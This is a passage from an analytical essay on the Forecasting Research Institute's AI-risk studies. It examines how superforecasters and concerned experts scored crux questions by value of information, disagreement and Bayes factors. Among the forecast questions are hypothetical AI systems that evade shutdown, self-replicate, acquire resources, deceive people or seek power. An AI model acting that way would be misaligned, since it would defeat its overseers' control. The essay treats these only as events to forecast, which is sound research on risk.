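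FRI's compromise is fair to both sides, but it isn't a forecast anyone has made. If A is right about the chance of a yes, the expected convergence is much smaller than VOD suggests. If the event is more likely than either camp thinks, the gap should grow in points, from 19.9 to 29.5 in the extreme case where a yes is certain.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate a version of VOI that weights one camp's changes of belief by the other camp's P(c). This shows how much the second camp expects the first to learn. B expects the company question to resolve 6.5% of its uncertainty about extinction. Using A's P(c) of 50% instead of B's 10% makes B's expected change of belief about four times as large. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a question the two versions rank very differently is an opportunity to bet, since one camp thinks the other will be more surprised than it expects to be.

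This version of VOI has the advantage that the two sides don't have to accept a compromise, but it doesn't measure convergence. B might learn a great deal and move away from A. The score also no longer equals the expected fall in B's uncertainty, because that equality depends on weighting the answers by B's own probabilities.

### Evidence about which camp is right

So far the camps have only updated on the answer, each in its own way. But if A said 50% and B said 10%, an onlooker can also learn something about A and B from the answer.

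The usual measure of this is the Bayes factor, the probability one camp gave to what happened divided by the probability the other camp gave to it. For the company question, the Bayes factor is 50 / 10 after a yes, or 5 to 1 in favour of A. After a no it is 90 / 50, or 1.8 to 1 in favour of B. For the treaty question, both camps gave the same probabilities, so the factor is 1 after either answer and an onlooker learns nothing about which camp to believe.

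An onlooker who starts with even odds between A and B multiplies those odds by the factor. They should then give A's view a probability of 83% if the answer to the company question is yes and 36% if it is no. Humanity's survival until 2100 would favour B by only 99.9 / 80, or 1.25 to 1, and that evidence would come 70 years later.

This onlooker is also the person for whom 30% is the right value of w, since half of 50% plus half of 10% is 30%. Their own estimate of extinction is 10.05%, and both questions would change it:

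| | Onlooker's estimate after a yes | Onlooker's estimate after a no | POM VOI for the onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty question | 20.2% | 5.7% | 7% |
| Company question | 25.1% | 3.6% | 15% |

The onlooker would learn about twice as much from the company question as from the treaty question, although each camp would learn more from the treaty question. The answer to the company question changes how much the onlooker trusts each camp, as well as what each camp believes. People who choose questions for a government or a funder often can't decide which camp to believe either, so they may choose the wrong questions if they use only the two camps' scores.

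### Questions that matter to neither camp

Rosenberg and colleagues report each camp's median forecast for every crux in the adversarial collaboration, and from these it is easy to calculate approximate Bayes factors:

| Event by the end of the decade | Concerned median P(c) | Skeptical median P(c) | Factor after a yes | Factor after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 for the concerned | 4.5 to 1 for the skeptics |
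| Evaluators find AI that can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 for the concerned | 1.3 to 1 for the skeptics |
| AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 1.1 to 1 for the skeptics | 1.2 to 1 for the concerned |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 for the skeptics | 1.1 to 1 for the concerned |

The question about testing had a VOI of zero for the median person in both camps and a VOD of almost zero, so it would come near the bottom of either ranking. But the two camps' forecasts were so far apart that either answer would count heavily against one camp.

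In the last two rows, the skeptics gave a slightly higher chance to reliable coding and twice the chance to new mathematics, which is the opposite of what the camps' names suggest. Rapid progress in these areas would have counted in the skeptics' favour as forecasters, even if many people would have found it concerning.

### Do P(c) and P(U) come from the same beliefs?

All of this assumes that each camp's forecasts of the crux and of extinction come from the same beliefs. The onlooker assumed that either A's or B's whole view of the world was right. If A's two forecasts come from separate beliefs, a correct forecast of c is evidence for the belief behind it but not for A's estimate of extinction.

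The question about testing probably fails this requirement. Someone may expect the US government to require tests because they know Washington well, and put extinction at 25% because they think alignment is hard. If the government does require tests, that is a good reason to trust this person about Washington, but it has little to do with alignment. Neither median would change after either answer, which suggests the participants saw it that way too.

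The company question could fail in a less obvious way. Suppose A expects AI agents to run a large company because it thinks they will be extremely capable, which is also why it fears them. B doubts they will run one because company law requires human directors. If the law keeps humans in charge, B will have been right for a reason unrelated to how capable or dangerous AI is, so the 1.8 to 1 in B's favour should count for very little on extinction. Asking both camps for their reasons as well as their forecasts would reveal this problem in advance.

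A second problem is that the camps may have different events in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues, who credit the suggestion to Alex Lawsen, point out that a question such as whether an AI will resist being shut down could resolve yes because of either an alarming event or an innocuous one. A worried person thinks of an AI that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic expects that most cases will only technically meet the criteria. If a harmless case resolves the question yes, the Bayes factor will favour the worried camp, even though the event was closer to what the skeptic imagined.

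The factors are also sensitive to small probabilities. The 25 to 1 in the table depends on the skeptics' 1%, and would be halved if they had said 2%. The participants forecast nearly the same question twice, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour. The concerned median was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the slow one, so the quick forecasts would give a factor of 40. The factors are ratios of medians, and members of each camp disagreed a good deal with one another, so a factor that favours the concerned camp does not favour a concerned participant who thought the event unlikely.

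An onlooker also can't simply multiply the factors from several questions. If A gives 50% and B gives 10% to each of two events, two yeses favour A by 25 to 1 only if both camps think the events are independent. If both camps expect the events to happen together or not at all, because each depends on how fast AI improves, the second yes adds nothing and the factor is still 5 to 1. Calculating the combined factor requires each camp's probability for every combination of answers, as in the 16-scenario survey for the superforecasters' tree. FRI didn't collect these probabilities in the adversarial collaboration.

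The tournament's forecasts of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7 to 1. Whether that factor should also apply to their extinction forecasts depends on how much of the experts' concern comes from expecting fast progress. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics and the concerned participants were about equally confident that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. If the camps mostly disagree about what such AI would do, a forecast about how soon AI can win medals tests a belief they largely share.

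## Combine individual scores into a shortlist

Careful forecasts on all 75 interview questions would have taken each person 25 hours, at 20 minutes a question. McCaslin and colleagues therefore used one-minute forecasts to choose 13 questions and asked for careful forecasts only on those. To combine many people's scores into one list, they had to decide whose scores to count and how to average them, and both decisions changed the result.

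### Thirteen places and six ways to qualify

The quick scores came from the eight skeptical superforecasters, so a list of the highest scorers would have contained only what mattered to skeptics. The researchers instead reserved places for different kinds of question:

| How a question qualified | Questions for 2030 | Questions for 2031 to 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| High VOI for the superforecasters | CQ30 | ZA50 |
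| High VOI for people standing in for the concerned experts | VL30, NG30 | EX50, VL70 |
| High VOD between the two groups | CX30 | CX70 |
| Fairly high VOI for both groups | ZD30 | None |
| Random choice from the bottom half of both groups' rankings | EX30 | HS50 |
| Most upvoted AI question on Metaculus | STQ9 | STQ247 |

Three of these questions are new here. HS50 resolves yes if charitable giving by the richest Americans falls sharply, if corruption worsens in the United States or the EU, or if autocracy spreads. STQ9 concerns a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer will pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges interview a machine and several humans by text and try to tell them apart. STQ247 resolves yes if a machine outscores at least two of three graduate students on a two-hour exam before 2040.

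The random choices were a check on the filter. If the quick scores were any good, EX30 and HS50 should have come near the bottom again when people thought for longer.

To fill the superforecasters' places on the shortlist, the researchers ranked questions by the group's median score. This hurt CX50, the question about AI killing more than a million people, which didn't make the list. In the quick round, CX50 had the highest average score of any question for the later years, 6.82%, but most of that came from one person, and a median doesn't reflect how far one score is above the rest. The researchers later restored CX50, along with HB30 on AI and nuclear weapons, in a follow-up survey that only superforecasters took. CX50 then came first in the superforecasters' ranking, but no concerned expert ever forecast on it.

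### Standing in for the experts

Experts had little time for forecasting surveys, so the researchers asked five teammates and collaborators who knew the concerned experts well to answer as they thought the experts would. Each picked and ranked ten questions from each of three periods and made quick forecasts only for those questions. The researchers combined the rankings by ranked-choice voting.

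For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' ratings had a strong negative correlation with the scores that real experts later produced. The stand-ins' first choice, VL30 on revenue from deep learning, ranked fourth of seven in the experts' scores, and their second choice, NG30 on an AI arms race, ranked fifth. EX30, the randomly chosen question about AI making purchases on its own, ranked second.

They did better on the later questions, where the correlation was moderate and in the right direction. Their first choice, EX50, still came fifth of six, but their second choice, VL70, came second. HS50, the other random choice, came last, as it should have.

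McCaslin and colleagues conclude that many of the 2030 questions they left out might have done better with these experts than the average question they kept. That is plausible, but there is little evidence either way. Only four or five experts answered each of the seven questions, so EX30's second place could be luck.

The mistake also affects the places reserved for high VOD. To calculate VOD, the researchers paired each superforecaster with each stand-in and took the median. CX30 and CX70 therefore qualified as the questions most likely to bring the camps together based on what five people imagined one camp to believe. A few real experts, if willing, could each have given one-minute forecasts on all 75 questions in 75 minutes.

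### The two camps' rankings

In the careful survey, seven or eight superforecasters answered each question, and between four and six experts did. Every figure is a group average:

| Question | Superforecasters: POM VOI | P(c) | Relative risk | Experts: POM VOI | P(c) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** | | | | | | |
| CX30: AI locks people out of money, voting or travel | 3.55% | 16% | 13.4 | 1.26% | 37% | 1.9 |
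| VL30: deep learning revenue keeps doubling | 1.68% | 33% | 2.5 | 0.64% | 17% | 1.2 |
| CQ30: extinction-level pathogens feasible | 1.37% | 39% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 25% | 0.8 |
| ZD30: a leading lab's AI deceives people | 0.98% | 32% | 3.2 | 0.85% | 66% | 1.1 |
| HB30: AI in nuclear weapons systems | 0.68% | 18% | 1.5 | – | – | – |
| STQ9: AI passes the Turing test in the bet | 0.27% | 43% | 1.1 | 0.15% | 57% | 0.8 |
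| NG30: AI arms race without a clear leader | 0.26% | 39% | 1.0 | 0.37% | 38% | 1.1 |
| EX30: AI makes purchases on its own | 0.02% | 35% | 1.0 | 0.98% | 54% | 1.6 |
| **After 2030** | | | | | | |
| CX50: AI kills over a million, weak response | 6.34% | 6% | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| ZA50: developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | 38% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 54% | 1.4 |
| VL70: high AI spending, hard alignment, little political attention | 0.54% | 38% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 19% | 4.2 |
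| CX70: no aligned AGI | 0.37% | 34% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 46% | 1.5 |
| EX50: AI executives or very productive research | 0.26% | 21% | 1.3 | 1.12% | 46% | 1.2 |
| HS50: failing institutions | 0.26% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.25% | 43% | 0.9 |
| STQ247: machines match graduate students | 0.14% | 53% | 1.0 | 4.19% | 60% | 1.4 |

The experts expected to learn much more from the later questions, which averaged 5.9%, than from the 2030 ones, which averaged 0.63%. The difference was statistically significant (p = .043) and held after removing any single question or respondent. The superforecasters' averages for the two periods were close, at 1.5% and 1.2%. The experts' results are a problem for anyone who wants early warnings that would matter to worried people. Their top question, CX70, can't resolve yes before 2070.

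Each expert also answered only a random few questions, so CX30's rank could reflect an unusual group of respondents. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the few experts who received CX30 may simply not have expected society to respond well to a warning.

### Where the rankings agree and where they don't

McCaslin and colleagues compare the two camps on the 13 questions that both answered. Three came in the top half for both, and the researchers single out four others on which the camps had nearly opposite opinions:

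| Question | Superforecasters' rank of 13 | Experts' rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| CX30 | 1 | 5 |
| ZA50 | 3 | 4 |
| VL70 | 6 | 2 |
| CQ30 | 4 | 12 |
| EX30 | 13 | 7 |
| STQ247 | 12 | 3 |
| CX70 | 7 | 1 |

Three shared questions is about what chance would produce, since two unrelated rankings of 13 questions would have 2.8 of their top six in common on average. The correlation between the camps' full rankings, calculated from the table of scores, is about 0.05, so the superforecasters' ranking was almost no help in predicting the experts'. "Opposite" is a bit strong for EX30 and CX70, because in each case one camp ranked the question in the middle.

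ZA50 is the strongest candidate for a shared question, since both camps placed it near the top and said it would raise their estimates. VL70 seems weaker because the superforecasters expected it to remove only half a percent of their uncertainty. Its high average among the experts probably depends on a few large answers, as most experts did not rate it especially highly compared with other questions.

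The four disagreements partly fit the familiar pattern, in which skeptics favour questions about harm and concerned people favour questions about capabilities and alignment. CQ30 doesn't fit neatly, because a panel's opinion about pathogens isn't a harm. The researchers suggest that such a question may do well because it leaves out the unlikely and divisive part, whether anyone would want to use the pathogen.

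CX70 is the most instructive of the four because a yes would move the two camps in opposite directions. The experts' factor of 1.5 would raise their average from 17% to about 25.5%, and the superforecasters' factor of 0.8 would lower theirs from 0.25% to 0.2%, so the gap would grow from about 17 points to 25. After a no, the experts would fall to about 10%, the superforecasters would hardly move, and the gap would shrink to 9.5 points. FRI's compromise between the two camps' forecasts of CX70 puts the probability of a yes at 40%, which makes the expected gap about 15.8 points. The experts' most informative question should therefore narrow the disagreement by only about one point on average.

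By contrast, a yes on CQ30 would lower the experts' estimate to 0.8 times its present level and raise the superforecasters' to 1.9 times. This would narrow the gap by three to four points, but the experts ranked CQ30 second from last.

### One respondent and the top of the list

CX30 leads the superforecasters' 2030 ranking because of the person whose hundredfold increase scored 25%. The eight scores average 3.55%, so they add up to about 28.4, and the other seven people contributed about 3.4 between them. Without the 25%, the average is:

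(8 × 3.55% − 25%) / 7 ≈ 0.5%

This would move CX30 from first place to about fifth among the eight questions for 2030, behind VL30, CQ30, ZD30 and HB30.

The average relative risk of 13.4 has the same cause. Of the other seven, three would not change their estimates after a yes and one would lower theirs. The average factor among the seven was 1, so as a group they did not expect CX30 to make extinction more likely. Someone who read only the full-group averages would conclude that skeptics see it as a serious warning sign.

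According to McCaslin and colleagues, CX50 also has its place because of one strong opinion. Extreme answers raised the averages throughout the superforecasters' data. For the interview questions, the mean relative risk was 3.6 in the 2030 group and 4.6 in the later group, but in both groups the middle half of the answers lay between 1 and 1.5. For most of these events, most superforecasters said that a yes would change their estimate slightly or not at all.

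One outlier also raised CX30's score among the experts, by saying that a yes would triple their estimate, but the effect was smaller than among the superforecasters. The other experts who answered the question also tended to rate it well. Its first place among the experts' 2030 questions is therefore more secure than its first place among the superforecasters', even though its average score is lower among the experts.

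### Means, medians, z-scores and pairwise wins

Whether to keep an extreme answer depends on what the shortlist is for. McCaslin and colleagues use the mean of the individual scores as their main result, arguing that in a very small group an apparent outlier may represent a real faction in the wider population. If CX30 would greatly change the forecast of one skeptic in eight, a government might well want to know that. The argument is weaker here because the same skeptic had scored CX30 at 1.8% two months earlier, so it isn't clear that even this person holds a settled view.

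The median has the opposite fault. If five of eight forecasters learned nothing from a question, its median score would be zero, however informative the other three found it. Ranking by medians therefore favors questions that are slightly informative to most forecasters over those that are very informative to a few. FRI filtered questions by median but reported means, which is why its filter rejected the question that ended up at the top.

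The researchers also report z-scores. For each respondent, they take the score for a question, subtract that person's average score over all questions, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the person's scores vary. They then average the results over respondents. This shows whether people rated a question highly by their own standards, and it limits the influence of any one person. When someone scores 15 questions, their highest score is always less than four standard deviations above their average, so one of eight respondents can add less than half a point to a question's mean z-score.

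Their last measure is pairwise wins. The researchers simulated many new groups by resampling the respondents they had, and counted how often each question scored higher than each of the others for the same period. The results for the superforecasters' leading questions are quite different from one measure to the next:

| Question | Mean POM VOI | Mean z-score | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CX30 | 3.55% | 0.13 | 83% |
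| VL30 | 1.68% | −0.04 | 59% |
| CQ30 | 1.37% | 0.57 | 75% |
| CX50 | 6.34% | 0.08 | 67% |
| ZA50 | 1.59% | 0.53 | 87% |
| VL70 | 0.54% | 0.67 | 64% |

VL30 has the second-highest mean of the 2030 questions but a z-score just below zero, so the average respondent rated it no higher than their other questions. VL70 has the highest z-score but a mean of about half a percent. Several people evidently thought it was one of the better questions but expected to learn little from any of them. Someone whose best question would resolve 20% of their uncertainty can give it the same z-score as someone whose best question would resolve 0.2%.

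The 67% for CX50 is roughly what one person's support would produce. Resampling usually means drawing as many respondents as the original group had, with repeats allowed. With seven respondents, any given person is missing from (6/7)⁷, or 34%, of the simulated groups and present in the other 66%. If CX50 wins whenever its one enthusiast is present and loses otherwise, it should win about 66% of its comparisons. CX30 does better because it would still beat the weakest questions, such as EX30, without its enthusiast.

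No difference between individual questions was statistically significant after the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. The correction guards against differences that look significant by luck when many pairs are compared. Every corrected p-value for the superforecasters was 1. The lowest corrected p-value for any pair was .638, for CX70 against HS50 among the experts' later questions, even though their averages were 14.71% and 0.25%. If the researchers counted the 15 possible pairs in that set, the uncorrected value was about .04.

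Groups of four to eight people, with a few answers many times larger than the rest, are too small to rank the questions, but the tests don't show that the questions are equally good either. The figures support a loose grouping at most, with ZA50 near the top on several measures, EX30 at the bottom for superforecasters, and most of the others in positions that might change with another eight people.

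The researchers used some judgment, as well as the scores, to choose the four questions for the superforecasters' full tree. Their rule was to take the question with the highest mean and the one with the highest z-score from each period. For 2030 that gave CX30 and CQ30. For the later years it gave CX50 and VL70, but they sensibly replaced VL70 with ZA50 because ZA50 had a mean three times as high, a z-score nearly as high and many more pairwise wins.

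### Score each person before averaging

A group score for CX30 can't be calculated by averaging everyone's probabilities first, because the superforecasters' average answers (16% and a relative risk of 13.4) fail the coherence check. The usual formula for the missing probability would give the group a negative chance of extinction if CX30 doesn't happen. CX50 has the same problem, since 6% times 23.2 is about 1.4, which is also above the limit of 1.

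Even when the averages are coherent, a VOI calculated from them can be badly wrong. For CX70, the experts' averages are a P(U) of 17%, a P(c) of 46% and a relative risk of 1.5. A single person with those beliefs would have a POM VOI of about 5%, but the six experts who answered had an average POM VOI of 14.71%.

Averaging experts' estimates hides information when an answer would move them in different directions. Suppose two experts both put extinction at 17% and give some event a 50% chance. One would go to 34% after a yes and to zero after a no, and the other would do the opposite. The question would score about 30% for each expert, because the answer would greatly change their estimate. But their average estimate is 17% whatever happens, so scoring the question on that average would give zero.

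McCaslin and colleagues calculated POM VOI for each person and then averaged the scores, and they warn that the percentages in their diagram of the experts' views don't reproduce those scores. The estimates above of how the gap would change after CX70 and CQ30 have a similar limitation. They show which way typical members of each camp would move, but a proper VOD calculation would use pairs of individuals.

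### Are the interview questions better than popular ones?

Interviews and question-writing are expensive, so the researchers compared the results with questions that already existed. They chose ten platform questions with a yes-or-no answer, mostly by the number of people who had forecast or traded on them. They limited the number written by well-known people, whose followings seemed to explain the popularity. Two of the ten were in the main survey. The rest went into the follow-up, which seven superforecasters completed:

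| Platform question | Superforecasters' mean POM VOI |
|---|---|
| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence? | 0.28% |
| Will an AI pass the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet? | 0.27% |
| Will simulating a human brain be the first route to human-level digital intelligence? | 0.23% |
| Will a machine match graduate students before 2040? | 0.14% |
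| Will the US limit the computing power that people or companies can have? | 0.13% |
| Will Americans see AI as a bigger existential risk than climate change? | 0.12% |
| Will AI reliably answer questions about a novel it has read? | 0.05% |
| Will robots meet the RoboCup organisation's goal of matching human footballers? | 0.02% |
| Will AI generate a high-quality film from a prompt? | 0.00% |
| Will a large language model beat a top chess grandmaster? | 0.00% |

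Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters had rated by then scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions for 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). For the later years they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not significant (p = .10). Although no two individual questions differed significantly, the 2030 comparison could reach significance because it pools all the questions.

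The two outliers account for much of the advantage, but not all of it. Averaging the published scores question by question gives a ratio of about ten for 2030, close to FRI's nine. Replacing CX30's 3.55% with 0.5% lowers it to between six and seven. For the later years, the same method gives a ratio of about twelve, or between four and five without CX50, which was one of the two questions that the original filter had rejected.

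A larger difficulty is that the researchers chose the two sets of questions differently. They picked most of the interview questions because they had scored well in the quick round, in several cases with these same superforecasters. They picked the platform questions because they were popular, and nobody searched all 265 for the most informative ones. Some of the ninefold difference may therefore come from how the questions were selected and not from the interviews. The two randomly chosen interview questions, EX30 and HS50, are weak evidence for this. They averaged 0.14%, compared with 0.12% for the ten platform questions. EX30 and HS50 came from the bottom half of the list, so a typical interview question is probably better than that, but the study didn't measure how much better.

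Popularity was never likely to be a good guide to VOI. McCaslin and colleagues note that when they checked Metaculus's top five questions in July 2024, two were about the US presidential election. Only one, on when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, seemed interesting mainly as a sign of something more important. They are not surprised that people who set out to find informative questions found more of them. The comparison adds an estimate of how much one kind of user gives up by using existing questions.

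Each question in the comparison had seven or eight raters, all skeptical superforecasters who had just spent eight weeks debating AI risk with concerned participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration. The debate may have made it easier for them than for other skeptics to see why a worried expert's question mattered, or they may already have learned whatever they could from the question. A larger group of skeptics who had not been through the debate might rank the questions differently.

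The concerned experts rated only two of the ten platform questions, along with eleven interview questions. The Turing test bet came last of the 13, and STQ247 came third, ahead of nine of the interview questions. The superforecasters had placed STQ247 twelfth. A researcher with only the experts' scores would have a much weaker case for the interview questions, at least against STQ247, the most popular question about human-level AI.

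The comparison also used VOI alone. A question can be nine times as informative to skeptics as another without bringing them closer to the experts, and it may push the camps apart, as a yes on CX70 would. The researchers could have calculated VOD from the careful forecasts for the 13 questions that both camps answered, but not for the other eight platform questions, because the experts never saw them.

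In August 2024, FRI put an even shorter list of questions on Metaculus. McCaslin and colleagues invited users to forecast extinction, four of the nearer-term questions, and extinction conditional on each of the four. They described the four, CX50, CX30, VL30 and ZA50, as the most informative indicators in the study. These are the superforecasters' top four by mean POM VOI, in that order. The list omits the experts' top two questions, CX70 and VL70. It includes CX50, which the experts never rated, and VL30, which they ranked ninth out of 13.

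## Use the scores in a debate between the camps

The superforecasters in the trees study had to guess what the concerned experts would answer. Most of them had been able to ask two months before their careful survey, when FRI put skeptics and concerned people on the same forum and told them to find the questions that divided them. Rosenberg and colleagues ran this adversarial collaboration from 1 April to 31 May 2023, with 11 people in each camp.

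### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers chose participants because they disagreed with each other. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. For the other camp, FRI wanted people who would put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 10%. It started with suggestions from Open Philanthropy's staff, then looked for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Recruiting this way guaranteed a wide gap between the camps and probably left out people in the middle, who might have been easiest to persuade.

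The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. FRI gave the skeptics Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which argue that AI could transform the world within decades, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no comparable readings or sessions that presented the skeptics' case to the concerned camp.

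Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes, usually with an FRI moderator. Most of the remaining debate took place in writing on the forum.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks FRI picked about 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into questions, and asked everyone to spend ten minutes on each, for a total of 33 quick questions. FRI then worded four questions more carefully, and participants spent about an hour on each. Participants gave the same kinds of probabilities as in the trees study. The researchers discarded 13 incoherent forecasts (2% of the total) before scoring the questions by VOI and VOD.

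### How far the estimates moved

U in this study was an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The camps' estimates were:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by 5 points, but little of that was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political and public response to AI risk, which grew quickly that spring after the release of GPT-4. One of those three went from 60% to 30%, which accounted for more than half of the whole camp's decline. Another participant found evidence that *Homo sapiens* was less deadly to other human species than they had assumed, and one came to think that AI might take over without killing everyone. The sixth gave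 no reason.

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One skeptic, who began at 0.000001%, considered during a call how likely that estimate was to change over the next seven years. The skeptic put the chance at about 50% and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. Since nobody should expect their own estimate to rise on average, the skeptic concluded that it was already too low and multiplied it by ten.

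### What each camp wanted to know

The table lists the five 2030 questions with the highest VOI for each camp, counting the quick and slow versions of a question as one, plus two that matter for VOD. Each figure is a separate median, so no row describes one person's beliefs.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned P(c) | Concerned P(U) after yes / no | Concerned POM VOI | Skeptical P(c) | Skeptical P(U) after yes / no | Skeptical POM VOI | POM VOD |
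|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% | −10.33% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Evaluators find AI that can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.35% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
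| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 32% / 22% | 0.41% | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 0.01% | 1.64% |
| The median tournament superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
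| Top superforecasters expect a technology capable of human extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| AI sways an election without human direction | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.09% | 0.3% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.03% | −0.04% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.38% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.04% | 2.01% |
| An AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.71% | 15% | 0.10% / 0.12% | 0.03% | −0.93% |
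| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.06% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 0.00% | 1.43% |
| World economy grows over 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 26% / 19.8% | 8.93% | 2% | 0.50% / 0.10% | 0.02% | −5.34% |

For 2030, each camp would learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. This is probably because, if people whose reasoning they trusted had become much more or less worried by then, something must have happened to convince them, rather than because participants would copy their peers.

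Rosenberg and colleagues think the camps distrust each other's reasoning, since the median skeptic would learn nothing from the alignment researchers' views. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about those views said they wouldn't change their forecasts at all, and one explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently. However, the question covered only reassuring news, and someone at 0.1% can't lower their forecast much. A better test would have asked the skeptics how their forecasts would change if the researchers' estimates had doubled.

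Otherwise, the lists have little in common. Concerned participants wanted to know about alignment and war, and skeptics about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power. The skeptics' ranking is also mostly unreliable below first place. When the researchers resampled the participants, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but many lower-ranked questions were hard to tell apart.

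Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp. One was whether the US economy would grow by more than 4% a year until 2030, which many participants thought had little to do with AI risk and wouldn't be very surprising. Another was whether AI would write five published review articles and five of Apple's most popular apps.

The scores are higher if each person can choose their own question. The median concerned participant's best question would resolve 5.3% of their uncertainty, and the median skeptic's 9.5%. But taking each person's highest score from a long list also selects for careless answers.

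### The question that narrowed the gap most

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Together, the quick and slow versions of this question were the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The runner-up, which came first for seven pairs, was whether AI would, without permission, write and deploy software that was better at writing AI.

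The figure of 5.35% comes from the median pair, a concerned participant whom FRI calls Yael and a skeptic called Blake:

| | Yael | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| P(c) | 31.5% | 15% |
| P(U) now | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| P(U) after a yes | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| P(U) after a no | 19.4% | 0.196% |

The pair's gap is 22.7 points. A yes to the best question in the study would widen it to about 30.3, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. At FRI's compromise probability of 22%, the expected gap is 21.7 points, so the question should bring the pair about 1 point closer on average.

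Rearranging the earlier formula for convergence helps to explain why the figure is so small. When the event is alarming, the worried person's expected fall in points is:

Expected fall = (P(U) − P(U|not c)) × (1 − w / P(c))

The first factor is how much a no would reassure them, and the second is how far the compromise probability, w, falls below their own. For Yael, this gives 3.5 × (1 − 22.2 / 31.5), or 1.04 points. Blake's estimate would rise by less than a hundredth of a point. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this differs from what people usually mean by convergence. The two move in the same direction after either answer, and the gap closes mainly when nothing alarming happens and the worried person becomes a little less worried.

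Other pairs of participants would resolve more of their disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, gave the METR question a 55% chance of resolving yes, and Flint, a skeptic, gave it 1%. A no would lower Riley's estimate of extinction risk from 30% to 23.9%. The compromise probability of a yes is only 10%, so the same formula gives an expected fall of about 5 points in their 29-point gap. On FRI's logarithmic scale, the question would resolve 23% of their disagreement.

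For many pairs the answer would not change the gap, and for a few the gap would grow. Concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner than expected, while others were reassured that evaluators would have caught it, perhaps in time for governments to respond.

You can't always tell from the camps' names who expects more from AI, either. Flint gave a 75% chance that a robot could assemble a detailed model car by 2030, and Yael gave 33%. Yael would be more worried if it happened, and their compromise of 55% is higher than her own forecast, so she should expect to end up more worried if the compromise is right. Their gap on extinction risk would grow by about 1 point, although the median pair would converge slightly on this question.

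### Questions that pushed the camps apart

The question about alignment researchers had the highest VOI of any 2030 question for the concerned camp and the worst VOD in the study. Riley would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic at one in a billion, wouldn't move. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and Claire 1%, which makes the compromise about 5%. The good news that Riley half expects will therefore probably not arrive, and the gap should grow from 30 points to about 32.9. (Rosenberg and colleagues print 33.1, which again applies a logarithmic percentage to a gap in points.)

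Economic growth did almost as badly, although it resolved nearly all the disagreement in FRI's invented example, where both people agreed about what it would mean for the risk. The real participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would happen by 2070 (the two camps' medians were 43% and 2%) and about what it would mean. Ten of the 22 said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some argued that AI systems capable of causing such growth would be dangerous. Others argued that people must have found a way to control such systems if they had managed to use them to grow the economy.

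### Whether the camps had understood each other

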